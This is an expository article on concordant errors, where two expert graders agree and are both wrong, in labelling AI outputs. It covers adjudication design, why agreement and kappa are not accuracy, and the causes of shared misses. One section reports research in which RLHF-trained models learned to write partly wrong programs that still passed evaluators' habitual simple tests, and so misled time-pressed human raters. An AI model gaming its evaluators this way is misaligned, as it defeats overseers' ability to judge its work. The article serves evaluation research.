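# Concordant errors: when two expert graders agree and are both wrong

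## How two graders and an adjudicator produce a label

A concordant error, or shared error, is a wrong verdict that two graders both give to the same item. It matters most in a common labelling method where two experts judge every item and a third looks only at the items on which they differ. Researchers often label AI outputs this way when no automatic check will do and someone has to read the medical answer or mathematical proof to decide whether it contains a flaw. The labels then serve as ground truth. Evaluators use them to compute benchmark scores or to calibrate automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. If both experts overlook the same flaw, their verdicts match, the third expert never sees the item, and the wrong label enters the dataset as if it were settled.

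### The procedure

In the simplest case, each item is one AI output and the verdict is pass or fail. Two experts grade the output using the same written guidelines, without seeing each other's verdicts. If the verdicts match (an agreed item), the shared verdict becomes the label. If they conflict (a disagreed item), a third expert, the adjudicator, reviews the item and decides the label. We call this design disagreement-triggered adjudication.

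*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which evaluates an AI system on the records of patients with a blood cancer, uses a nearly standard version of this procedure. Two annotators independently answered each question about a patient. When their answers differed, a senior haematologist saw both side by side, with the evidence each annotator had selected, and could adopt either or write a third. If only one annotator had abstained, the haematologist checked the other's answer rather than accepting it by default. Matching answers entered the reference standard without adjudication. Questions that both annotators declined to answer were dropped from the evaluation, also without adjudication.

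Other teams change who settles a conflict, or what counts as one. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, had its two annotators discuss each conflict first, and a senior researcher decided only if they could not agree. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had experts grade proofs from 0 to 7 and treated two grades as a disagreement only if they differed by more than one point, so a 5 and a 6 did not conflict. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which concerns multi-step reasoning, had annotators judge every substantive step of a response and sent the whole response to the adjudicator if they disagreed on even one. This happens more often than disagreement over a single overall verdict would. The adjudicator reviewed 823 of the 2,598 responses, and the other 1,775 went into the dataset without adjudication.

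The graders can also be language models. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) had two models tag research papers with methodological concerns. It provisionally kept the 217 sets of tags that matched and used a third model, GPT-6 Astra, to review the 40 papers on which the tags differed. The third model could add concerns that both of the first two had missed, but at this stage it could do so only in papers where those two disagreed about something else.

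Some teams send items to the adjudicator for a second reason besides disagreement. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* also sent a response when its labels failed a consistency check, and four responses were sent for that reason alone. Such a check can flag an item the graders agreed on, provided their shared mistake is inconsistent with another label on the same item.

### Why the third expert sees only disputed items

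The main attraction of this design is that it needs fewer expert readings. If two experts read 1,000 outputs and disagree on 15% of them, it takes 2,150 readings, against 3,000 for three experts reading everything. The skipped readings also look the least useful. When an item has a single correct verdict and two experts disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong, so the adjudicator is working on an item where a mistake certainly exists. A third reading of an agreed item might well just confirm the label. Disagreements can also help improve the labelling protocol. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert settled each disputed item, and the team then used the pattern of disputes to revise the protocol. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) already described expert adjudication of the remaining disagreements as typical in computational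 linguistics.

This procedure assumes that when two graders agree, they are right, or wrong too rarely to matter. Passonneau and Carpenter reject the reasoning behind this assumption in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). The reasoning is that because there are many ways to be inaccurate and only one way to be accurate, people who choose the same label have presumably chosen the right one. That has some force when graders choose among twenty categories. With pass or fail, there is only one wrong label, so two graders who are both wrong about an item always agree. The assumption then depends on the two experts making their mistakes on different items, but experts with the same training and the same instructions may well overlook the same thing.

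### What counts as a wrong verdict

A grader's verdict can be an error only if there is a standard to judge it against. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in the first recommendation of *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, say that measurement error has no meaning until researchers define the property a study is meant to measure. The standard here is the reference verdict, the one that the most careful review protocol would produce. Such a protocol might include more time for each reviewer, open access to sources and a panel to deliberate with. A grader makes an error when their verdict differs from the reference verdict. The reference verdict can itself be mistaken, so any error rate is relative to a stated protocol.

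Experts can also differ without anyone being wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels that annotators assign for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. It does not count variation that reflects real ambiguity in the task or the annotators' subjectivity. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* uses the term "reasonable pluralism" for deep disagreement among reasonable experts, and its team escalated such items to a larger group working under the same guidelines. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) allows an item to have more than one correct rating. In its mathematical model, forcing raters to pick one answer loses information even if they never make a mistake.

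An item is contestable if reviewers following the careful protocol find more than one defensible verdict. Two graders who both pass such an item have not made a concordant error, even if a third expert would have failed it. For example, a medical answer that gives ten times the correct dose is flawed no matter who grades it, but whether an answer is too cautious about recommending a hospital visit may be contestable. Many items will fall between these cases, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) described its field as lacking both a theory and workable procedures for separating error from plausible variation. The practical course is to ask the careful reviewers for their reasons and to count contestable items separately from both errors and settled items.

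### Both right, one wrong, both wrong

Suppose every item has a single reference verdict. Each of the two graders is either right or wrong about the item, so there are four possible combinations. The counts below, for a dataset of 1,000 outputs, are invented.

| | Second grader right | Second grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader right** | 816 items: verdicts match, label correct, no review | 80 items: verdicts conflict, adjudicator decides |
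| **First grader wrong** | 70 items: verdicts conflict, adjudicator decides | 34 items: verdicts match, label wrong, no review |

The adjudicator reviews the 150 items on which exactly one grader was wrong, but not the 34 on which both were. The people running the evaluation can't see this table because they have no reference verdicts. They see 850 matches and 150 conflicts, and nothing on the grading sheet distinguishes the 34 wrong labels among the matches from the 816 right ones.

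Two quantities describe the damage. The hidden error rate, h, is the share of agreed items whose agreed verdict is wrong, here 34 out of 850, or 4%. The residual label error, r, is the share of all items whose final label is wrong once adjudication is over. Let D be the disagreement rate, the share of all items on which the two graders conflict, and let a be the adjudicator's error rate on those items. A wrong final label can arise in only two ways. Either the graders agreed, which happens on a share 1 − D of the items, and their verdict was wrong, or they disagreed and the adjudicator chose wrongly. Adding the two gives

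r = (1 − D)h + D·a

If the adjudicator errs on 10% of the disputed items in the example, then r = 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.049, or 49 wrong labels in 1,000. Halving the adjudicator's error rate would lower r to about 4.2%. Even a perfect adjudicator would lower it only to 3.4%, because the first term does not depend on a.

The final accuracy also depends more on h the more often the graders agree, so low disagreement is less reassuring than it looks. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, roughly 68% of the responses bypassed the adjudicator; in the first pass of *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, about 84% of the papers did. The grading itself provides D, but estimating h or a requires someone to establish reference verdicts.

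Beigman Klebanov and Beigman studied a quantity closely related to h. They divided items into easy ones, on which annotators agree, and hard ones, on which annotators in effect flip coins, and asked what proportion of the agreed items were hard ones on which the guesses happened to match. This quantity differs from h because it includes matching guesses that are correct, whereas h counts only agreed verdicts that are wrong. But they still treated the quality of the agreed items as something to estimate in its own right.

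### Passing a flawed output, failing a sound one

A concordant error occurs when both graders pass an output that contains a flaw or both fail one that is sound. In the invented example, suppose the graders jointly passed 700 outputs, of which 30 contain a flaw, and jointly failed 150, of which 4 are sound. The error rate is then about 4.3% among the joint passes and 2.7% among the joint fails. The value of h, 4%, is the average of these two rates weighted by group size.

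A shared wrong pass requires both experts to miss a flaw, so it depends on the detection rate, the probability that a grader notices a flaw that is present. A shared wrong fail requires both to object to something that is fine, as when two mathematicians reject a valid but unfamiliar step in a proof. Wrong passes raise a model's score and wrong fails lower it, so a single figure for h is not enough to correct the score.

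Two graders who both fail an output, unlike two who both pass it, can have different reasons, and one or both of those reasons may be spurious. A scheme that records only pass or fail counts this as agreement. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, annotators also recorded why a step failed, and a mismatch in reasons counted as a disagreement, so some of these items can be reviewed.

### Agreement is not accuracy

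Percent agreement, the figure that most often accompanies two-grader labels, is the share of items on which the graders gave the same verdict. It equals 1 − D. In the example it is 85%, made up of 81.6% of items on which both graders were right and 3.4% on which both were wrong. If both had been wrong on 81.6% and right on 3.4%, percent agreement would still be 85%. Passonneau and Carpenter give the limiting case, in which two annotators always choose the wrong answer on a two-way task and so agree perfectly. Percent agreement measures reliability, in the sense of consistency, whereas validity is correctness against a standard. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with thermometers. One whose repeated readings stay within 0.1°C is more reliable than one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The more reliable thermometer could still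 lack validity, because it could read two degrees too high every time.

Cohen's kappa, the best-known refinement, adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by guessing. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so Po is 0.70. One coder labelled 30% of the utterances as statements and the other 40%, so Pe is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and κ = 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. This calculation uses only the coders' own labels. If both coders' labels were all reversed, every right answer would become wrong, but kappa would still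 be about 0.35. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it can't detect when two careful graders make the same misjudgement.

Kappa can also be low when most labels are correct. Erdmann and colleagues calculate that a test that correctly classifies 95% of cases with the condition and 95% of those without it has a kappa of only 0.14 when 1% of cases have the condition. Common rules of thumb class that value as poor. Kappa alone therefore does not establish whether the labels are good or bad.

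Agreement figures are useful for measuring reliability. According to *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes* (Craggs and Wood, 2005), reliable data show that the labels do not depend unduly on one person's idiosyncrasies and that the coders share an understanding of the categories. The paper also cites a coding manual that presents kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy", which is a misreading, because coders can share a mistaken understanding. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement too, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes. Inferring accuracy from the two graders' agreement requires additional information, either reference verdicts for some of the items or a probability model of how graders come to their ratings, as in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989).

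## How many shared errors to expect, and why agreement cannot reveal them

If two graders grade every item, a team can measure how often they disagree, but it cannot work out from that alone how often they are wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an exact equation relates the disagreement rate to the graders' error rates, but it also includes the rate of shared errors, which the team does not know.

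### One equation, two unknowns

Let e be the share of all items on which a grader gives the wrong verdict, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for both graders. Let c be the share of items on which both are wrong. Each grader then errs alone on a share e − c of the items. With only two possible verdicts, the graders disagree exactly when one of them errs alone, so the disagreement rate is

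D = 2(e − c), or equivalently e = D/2 + c.

If the graders have different error rates e₁ and e₂, the equation becomes D = e₁ + e₂ − 2c. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) gives a short proof of this general form. In the invented dataset of the previous section, one grader was wrong on 104 items and the other on 114, and they shared 34 errors. The equation correctly gives 104 + 114 − 68 = 150 disagreements.

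Because c cannot be negative, e is at least D/2, so disagreement limits how accurate the graders can be. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses agreement rates this way to set an upper limit on the accuracy of the weakest expert. If two experts agree on 80% of questions and every question has one right answer, at least one of them is right no more than 90% of the time.

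There is no comparable upper limit on the experts' error rate. The equation allows c to take any value from zero up to 1 − D, at which point every agreed verdict is wrong. With 15% disagreement, e could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The upper end is implausible for competent experts, but ruling it out requires outside knowledge about them. Grading more items gives a more precise value of D, but c could still be anywhere from zero to 1 − D.

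### The Open Proof Corpus

Estimating e requires an assumption about c, usually that the graders err independently. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicitly in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right, with probability (1 − p)², or both wrong, with probability p². Solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² gives p ≈ 5%, which Dekoninck and colleagues take as a sign of low noise.

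The same assumption fixes the rate of shared errors at p², or about 0.26%, which is one or two of the roughly 500 proofs that two judges read. But the data fit a shared error rate of c = 5% equally well. Each judge's error rate would then be 4.8% + 5% = 9.8%, and both judges would have given the same wrong verdict on about 25 of those proofs. The hidden error rate h is 0.3% in the first case and 5.5% in the second. The paper's margin of error of ±2.6 percentage points on the agreement rate doesn't cover this uncertainty. Moving agreement across that whole range changes the independence estimate of p only from about 3.6% to 6.5%.

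There is some reason to doubt that the judges' errors are independent. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked a flaw, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. If the judges' errors are mostly overlooked flaws, they fall only on flawed proofs, which make up 57% of the corpus according to its own labels. Suppose the judges never reject a sound proof and miss every flaw with the same probability. Then the observed disagreement implies that they miss about 9% of flaws and that c is about 0.5%, which is already twice the figure above even with all flaws equally hard to spot.

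Later work on proof checking also suggests that human graders miss a fair number of flaws, though it doesn't give a rate. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) concludes that the human labels in the corpus's test set are too noisy for evaluating strong automated proof graders. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators had marked correct but AI verifiers had rejected. When the verifier was GPT-5 mini or stronger, most of the rejections identified a real and critical flaw. Because the sample included only proofs that a verifier had rejected, the result doesn't show how often annotators err overall or how often two of them would miss the same flaw.

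Dekoninck and colleagues also use the 90.4% as the human baseline for judging accuracy and compare it with 89.3% for a single pass of GPT-5. The comparison is reasonable if both numbers measure agreement with a human label. But 90.4% is hard to defend as a measure of human accuracy, since the paper's own independence assumption implies that the judges are 95% accurate. With c = 5%, their accuracy would be 90.2%.

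### Flaws that are hard for everyone

Two graders who never confer can still share many errors, because some flaws are harder to notice than others. Let s be the detection rate of a particular flaw. Two graders reading separately both miss that flaw with probability (1 − s)². Averaged over all flaws, the share that both miss is

E[(1 − s)²] = (1 − E[s])² + Var(s),

where E[s] is the average detection rate and Var(s) is its variance, a measure of how much detection rates differ from flaw to flaw. This is just the rule that the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The first term is the answer if all flaws were equally hard. Variance is never negative, so unequal difficulty can only add shared misses. If one grader has missed a flaw, it is probably one of the harder ones, and the other grader is more likely to have missed it too. Statisticians call this conditional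 dependence: the graders' errors remain correlated even among items with the same reference verdict.

The result comes from research on safety-critical software. Engineers had hoped to make systems reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and running them side by side. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write to a specification that would fail on a given input. They showed that two programs drawn at random fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that the excess is exactly the variance of that proportion across inputs. The excess disappears only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. They illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing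 tails, and under another a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely and the same one always applies to both coins, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The gap is small for the coins but can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which a program fails on 0.58% of demands on average. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of demands, about 110 times the rate that independence would give. They also recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and versions failed together far too often for independence to be credible. Even so, groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single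 versions, so a second grader may well be worth having even when errors overlap.

Looking for flaws in an AI output is more like looking for faults in a finished program than writing one. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the variance result to fault-finding. If a team applies the same fault-finding procedure twice, the chance that both applications miss a randomly chosen fault is at least as high as it would be if the misses were independent. The two chances are equal only if all faults are equally hard to find.

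Matters can be better when the two procedures differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, had already extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, each with its own difficulties. Applied to two graders who miss a given flaw with probabilities m₁ and m₂, the extended formula is

E[m₁m₂] = E[m₁]E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂).

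The covariance is positive when the same flaws tend to be hard for both graders. It is negative when flaws that are hard for one grader tend to be easy for the other, and shared misses are then rarer than under independence. The 2001 review found no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real software project, although the paper on fault detection described gains from using different procedures as more plausible in fault detection. Two experts with the same training and guidelines seem closer to one procedure applied twice than to two different procedures.

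There is also some direct evidence that experts disagree less than they would if their errors were independent. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts voted on comparisons between structures, and a vote counted as an error if it went against a numerical score. Disagreement was below the level expected under independence for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. The paper attributes this to a criterion that the experts share. Because comparisons that are hard for everyone would also lower disagreement, it compares experts only on comparisons of similar measured difficulty. Under either explanation, the errors are not independent. However, the experts may have been right in some of the votes counted as errors.

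### Equal skill, unequal agreement

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and neither of the two graders ever fails a sound output. Half the flaws are easy, and each grader catches 95% of them on average. The other half are hard, and each grader catches 45% of them on average, so each finds 70% of all the flaws on average. The expected counts are as follows.

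| | 150 easy flaws | 150 hard flaws | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both graders notice the flaw** | 135.4 | 30.4 | 165.8 |
| **Only one notices it (disagreement)** | 14.3 | 74.3 | 88.5 |
| **Both miss it (shared error)** | 0.4 | 45.4 | 45.8 |

About 46 flawed outputs pass both graders, and 88 or 89 outputs go to the adjudicator because the graders disagree. The hidden error rate, which is the share of agreed labels that are wrong, is 45.8 out of 911.5, or 5.0%. Even if the adjudicator resolves every disagreement correctly, 4.6% of all items remain mislabeled. Nearly all of these errors involve hard flaws.

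If every flaw instead has the same detection rate, 0.70, each grader still misses 90 flaws, but the expected number of shared misses falls to 27 and disagreements rise to 126. Because D = 2(e − c) and e has not changed, each shared error removed adds two disagreements. The next table includes two further cases. In one, both graders always notice the same 70% of the flaws and never notice the rest. In the other, the graders have opposite strengths. One notices half of the flaws with probability 0.95 and the remaining half with probability 0.45, and the second grader's probabilities are reversed. Every grader in the table is wrong on 9% of outputs.

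| How detection varies | Disagreements | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Shared errors | Hidden error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 30% of flaws invisible to both | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Same half of the flaws hard for both | 88.5 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 45.8 | 5.0% |
| All flaws equally hard | 126 | 87.4% | 0.62 | 27 | 3.1% |
| Graders have opposite strengths | 163.5 | 83.7% | 0.51 | 8.3 | 1.0% |

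Raw agreement and kappa are both misleading here, because they are higher for the graders with more hidden errors. According to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, computational linguists had settled on a kappa of around 0.67 as the threshold for acceptable data. The graders who find the same flaws hard to spot would meet that threshold with 46 hidden errors, while those for whom all flaws are equally hard would fall below it with 27.

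High agreement can still be a good sign, because graders also agree more when they make fewer mistakes. The table excludes this effect by holding e fixed. In a real project e is unknown, so high agreement could mean that the graders rarely err or that they err together.

In this example, D is 8.85% for the graders who share hard flaws. From this, the independence formula gives an error rate of 4.6% and about 2 shared errors in 1,000 outputs, but the true number is 46. Part of the gap is because the formula understates e, but even with the correct value, 9%, assuming independence across all 1,000 outputs would give only about 8 shared errors. Accounting for all the errors being on the 300 flawed outputs raises the number to 27, and unequal difficulty explains the other 19.

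### Chance agreement on hard items

Graders can also share an error by guessing. In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's model, annotators label hard items by flipping a coin. If the coins are fair, two annotators will, on average, disagree on half the hard items and agree by accident on the other half, so each disagreement implies about one accidental agreement among the items that nobody reviews.

The paper's main example has 1,000 items, two equally common categories and 100 disagreements, for a kappa of 0.8. About 100 of the 900 agreed items, or 11%, are accidental agreements, and the upper limit on that share at 95% confidence is 13.8%. To keep the limit at 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 items, for a kappa of 0.93. The paper also applies the model to a real project in which two annotators classified 992 definite descriptions and disagreed on 121. The limit there is 15%.

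If hard items have a correct label, which is doubtful for some linguistic tasks according to the paper, two graders who label them by fair coin flip and agree are both wrong half the time. The 11% of accidental agreements then corresponds to a hidden error rate of about 5.6%. For the Open Proof Corpus, where disagreement is 9.6%, the same reasoning gives c = 4.8% and e = 9.6%. These values are very close to the alternative described above, so 5% shared errors is a plausible guess.

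The model's estimate of c from D depends on an assumption about how graders behave on hard items. Suppose instead that every hard item contains a flaw and that each grader independently misses it with probability 0.8. Both graders then miss 64% of these flaws and disagree on 32%, so 100 disagreements would come with 200 shared errors, where fair coins would give 50. The paper estimates the weighting of each grader's coin from that grader's votes on the disagreed items, but this would not reveal the difference, because two graders with the same miss rate split their disagreements evenly whatever that rate is. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call the model a simplification, since there may be several degrees of hardness and graders can also make mistakes on easy items. Other statistical methods that try to infer shared errors from the graders' verdicts alone need similar assumptions.

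Requiring more annotators to agree reduces the problem. With 800 easy items out of 1,000, a third annotator lowers the paper's limit on accidental agreements from 13.8% to 7.7%. Five annotators who are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items would keep accidental agreements within 5%, even though their kappa would probably be a mediocre 0.64. The benefit again depends on whether some items are harder than others. In the example with 300 flawed outputs, a third grader with the same detection rates would reduce the flaws everyone misses from 27 to 8 if all flaws were equally hard, but from 46 to 25 if half were hard for everyone.

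### More than two possible verdicts

Shared errors should be rarer when there are many ways to be wrong. Let w be the share of items on which both graders are wrong, and m the proportion of those on which they give the same wrong answer. The rate of shared errors is then c = wm, and the disagreement rate is D = 2e − w(1 + m). With pass-or-fail grading, m is 1 and this reduces to the original equation. If graders choose a mark from 0 to 7, and those who err are independently and equally likely to choose any of the seven wrong marks, m is 1/7. Of 46 items on which both graders erred, six or seven would escape review, and the adjudicator would see the rest.

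But wrong answers are seldom equally tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Human experts may vary more in their wrong answers, but the results apply directly to projects that use two language models as graders.

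A more detailed answer form also does little to reveal missed flaws. Two graders who overlook the same flaw and find no others will both report nothing, so their answers will still match.

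## Why experts miss the same flaws in AI outputs

Two graders may both miss a flaw because of the flaw itself or because of the conditions they both work under. Studies of people checking AI outputs give examples of several such causes. Few of these studies isolate one cause from the others, so there is better evidence about how each cause works than about how many shared errors it produces.

### A small false claim in a mostly correct answer

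In one medical dataset, a chatbot answer lists possible reasons for a teenager's greasy stools. It says that Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis can inflame the gut, leading to malabsorption and greasy stools. This is true of Crohn's disease, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't have this effect because it affects the colon, and the body absorbs fat before that point. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports that a medical expert found no error in this passage, then called the mistake major after reading a comment that explained it.

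The only false part of that sentence is the name of one disease. A grader who asks whether the sentence sounds right will pass it. To catch the flaw, a grader has to check the claim separately for each disease, and two busy graders may both skip that step.

A single rating for a whole answer hides even more flaws. Cecil and Freedman had annotators rate each answer on a three-point scale before reviewing it section by section. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest average rating contained at least one section that the study's final labels marked as wrong. For answers with only one or two sections, all of them wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate".

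Earlier work on code found that even long reviews miss planted flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes per example, and could run the code and consult manuals, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models asked to criticise the same code. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers making few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, and lastly to some bugs being very hard to spot. Ordinary bugs are probably easier to find, because the contractors who inserted these had tried to hide them from an AI critic. But the models also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called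 flawless.

### When "no error" is the default

A grader has to notice something wrong to fail an output, but can pass one after checking every claim or only skimming the page. The recorded verdict is the same either way. Two inattentive graders therefore tend to pass the same output, even if it is flawed, but are unlikely to both object to the same sound output.

Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, and each grader skims half the outputs and passes them, but reads the rest carefully and catches every flaw. If each grader skims a random half, the two halves overlap on a quarter of the outputs. Both graders then pass a flawed output in 5% of cases, and they disagree in 10%. If they skim the same half, perhaps because those outputs are the longest, both pass a flawed output in 10% of cases, and they never disagree.

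Graders can also stop reading once an output seems easy to classify. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) asked an annotator whether outputs from coding models contained an attempt to call a software tool. The annotator answered no on 12 outputs where an automatic classifier had found a call. In 11 of them, the call came after a block of ordinary code. According to Wang and Sang, the annotator saw the code, took the output for a direct answer and read no further. A second annotator with the same habit would have agreed with the first.

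Instructions can strengthen graders' default of reporting no error. Cecil and Freedman told their annotators to expect that many, if not most, sections would be accurate. They also told an automated judge that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. Such warnings are a sensible way to limit false alarms, but they make every grader who reads them more reluctant to report a doubtful claim. The study had no comparison group without the warning, so the size of this effect is unknown.

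### The same training, instructions or answer key

Reviewers cannot spot some flaws without specific knowledge. The contractors in the code study sometimes did not know the Python library that a program used. A second reviewer from the same pool would often not know it either, and a longer review would help only if the reviewer realised there was something to look up.

Shared professional knowledge can also make people less inclined to check. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts later confirmed errors in the sections each group had annotated. AI researchers had found 37% of these errors, students training for medical professions 22%, and medical professionals 12%. The AI researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. If that explains the difference, two doctors who learned the same slightly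 wrong fact would both accept it. The groups annotated different sections, which were not random samples, so the ranking is only suggestive.

Written guidelines can also cause shared misses. Under Cecil and Freedman's guidelines, verifying references was not part of the annotators' task, although they could mark a reference they already knew to be false. Two annotators who follow this rule will both pass a section whose only flaw is an invented journal article, which is correct under the guidelines. But the medical experts who later reviewed the sections were instructed to count nonexistent publications as minor inaccuracies, so by that standard the annotators made a concordant error. Training graders to follow the guidelines more closely would make such errors more common.

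A faulty answer key can lead graders to fail correct answers as well as pass wrong ones. Suppose two graders mark solutions to a physics problem against a reference solution that contains a sign error. If both trust the reference, they will fail a correct solution and pass one that repeats the mistake. An adjudicator with the same reference would probably do the same, so a third reading would help only if the adjudicator solved the problem from scratch.

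### The same time limit

Graders who have only a few minutes tend to use the same shortcuts, and a model can learn to produce outputs whose flaws those shortcuts miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that human raters would approve of, usually with an automatic stand-in for the raters. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

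Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but the outputs were correct barely more often. On the reading task, the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training signal and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

The programming task shows how many graders can share such a blind spot. Evaluators usually tested a program on a few simple inputs, running 2.4 tests on average, and avoided large or complicated ones. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators came up with. A second evaluator with the same ten minutes would probably write similar tests and accept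 the same programs.

In published results, two evaluators' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If evaluators' errors were independent among programs of the same true correctness, the correlation between two evaluators would be about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The much higher observed correlation is evidence of strong conditional dependence, assuming that the figures come from comparable sets of programs.

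Wen and colleagues did not run the same evaluators without a time limit, so the results can't separate the effects of time pressure and lack of skill. The evaluators were students and freelancers, and the models were small and are now well behind newer systems. The fifty-minute code reviews suggest that more time would not remove every shared miss.

### The same screen or the same AI-written summary

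Graders cannot find a flaw in text that their software does not show them. Wang and Sang's program stored at most 4,000 characters of each model output. Of the 98 outputs they sampled to check their classifier, 10 reached this limit, all from the largest model. Neither the two annotators nor the classifier could see any tool call after character 4,000. Of the 100 first outputs stored for that model, 18 reached the limit, and the files don't show how many calls were lost. An adjudicator working from the same files could not have seen those calls either.

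An earlier cutoff affected only the first annotator, whose copies ended at 2,400 characters, while the second received everything the program had stored. They agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs that both saw in identical form. Of their 12 disagreements in the whole sample, 11 were on outputs longer than 2,400 characters. Most of these probably came from the first annotator's habit of stopping early, and Wang and Sang traced only one mistake to missing text. Still, the disagreements prompted a closer look at the long outputs. A cutoff that applies to both graders removes the same evidence for both, so it doesn't cause disagreements that would prompt such a check.

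An AI-written summary or list of problems could have a similar effect if both graders start from it. When McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers a model-written critique, the reviewers often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. Two reviewers who began with the same critique would probably miss the flaws it missed. They might also repeat its false alarms, since the model sometimes described nonexistent bugs. Reviewers with a critique did write more thorough reviews than those without one, so such help may reduce the total number of missed flaws while making the remaining misses more alike.

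### Medical answers reviewed a second time

Cecil and Freedman's dataset, MDHJudgments, comes close to showing how much reviewers would miss if they checked only graders' disagreements. It contains 541 answers from three chatbots to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The prompts for 140 of these answers included an instruction to insert a factual error. Annotators marked whether each section of an answer, roughly a paragraph or a list item, contained an error.

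In 1,741 sections, two or more annotators all agreed that there was a claim to check. They disagreed about whether the claim was wrong in 402 of these sections (23%). They agreed in the other 1,339, and their verdict was "error" in only six of those.

Adjudicating only disagreements would have covered just the 402 sections. Cecil and Freedman also had a language model, GPT-5, judge the sections, and it flagged 389 that no annotator had marked as wrong. They added 35 sections where a planted error should have been but neither the annotators nor the model had found one, and eight that annotators had marked but the model had not. At least one medical expert and one fact checker then reviewed each of the 834 sections.

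The paper does not give confirmation rates by candidate source, but its agreement counts show how often reviewers found an error in sections the model had flagged and in sections it had not. If two reviewers of the same kind read a section, each counts for half.

| | Sections | Medical experts found an error | Fact checkers found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model flagged the section** | 592 | 530 (90%) | 514 (87%) |
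| **Model did not flag it** | 242 | 173 (71%) | 115 (48%) |

Medical experts rejected 62 of the 592 flagged sections, which include the 389 that only the model found. Even if all 62 rejections were among those 389, the experts would have confirmed the other 327, or 84%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 80% for fact checkers.

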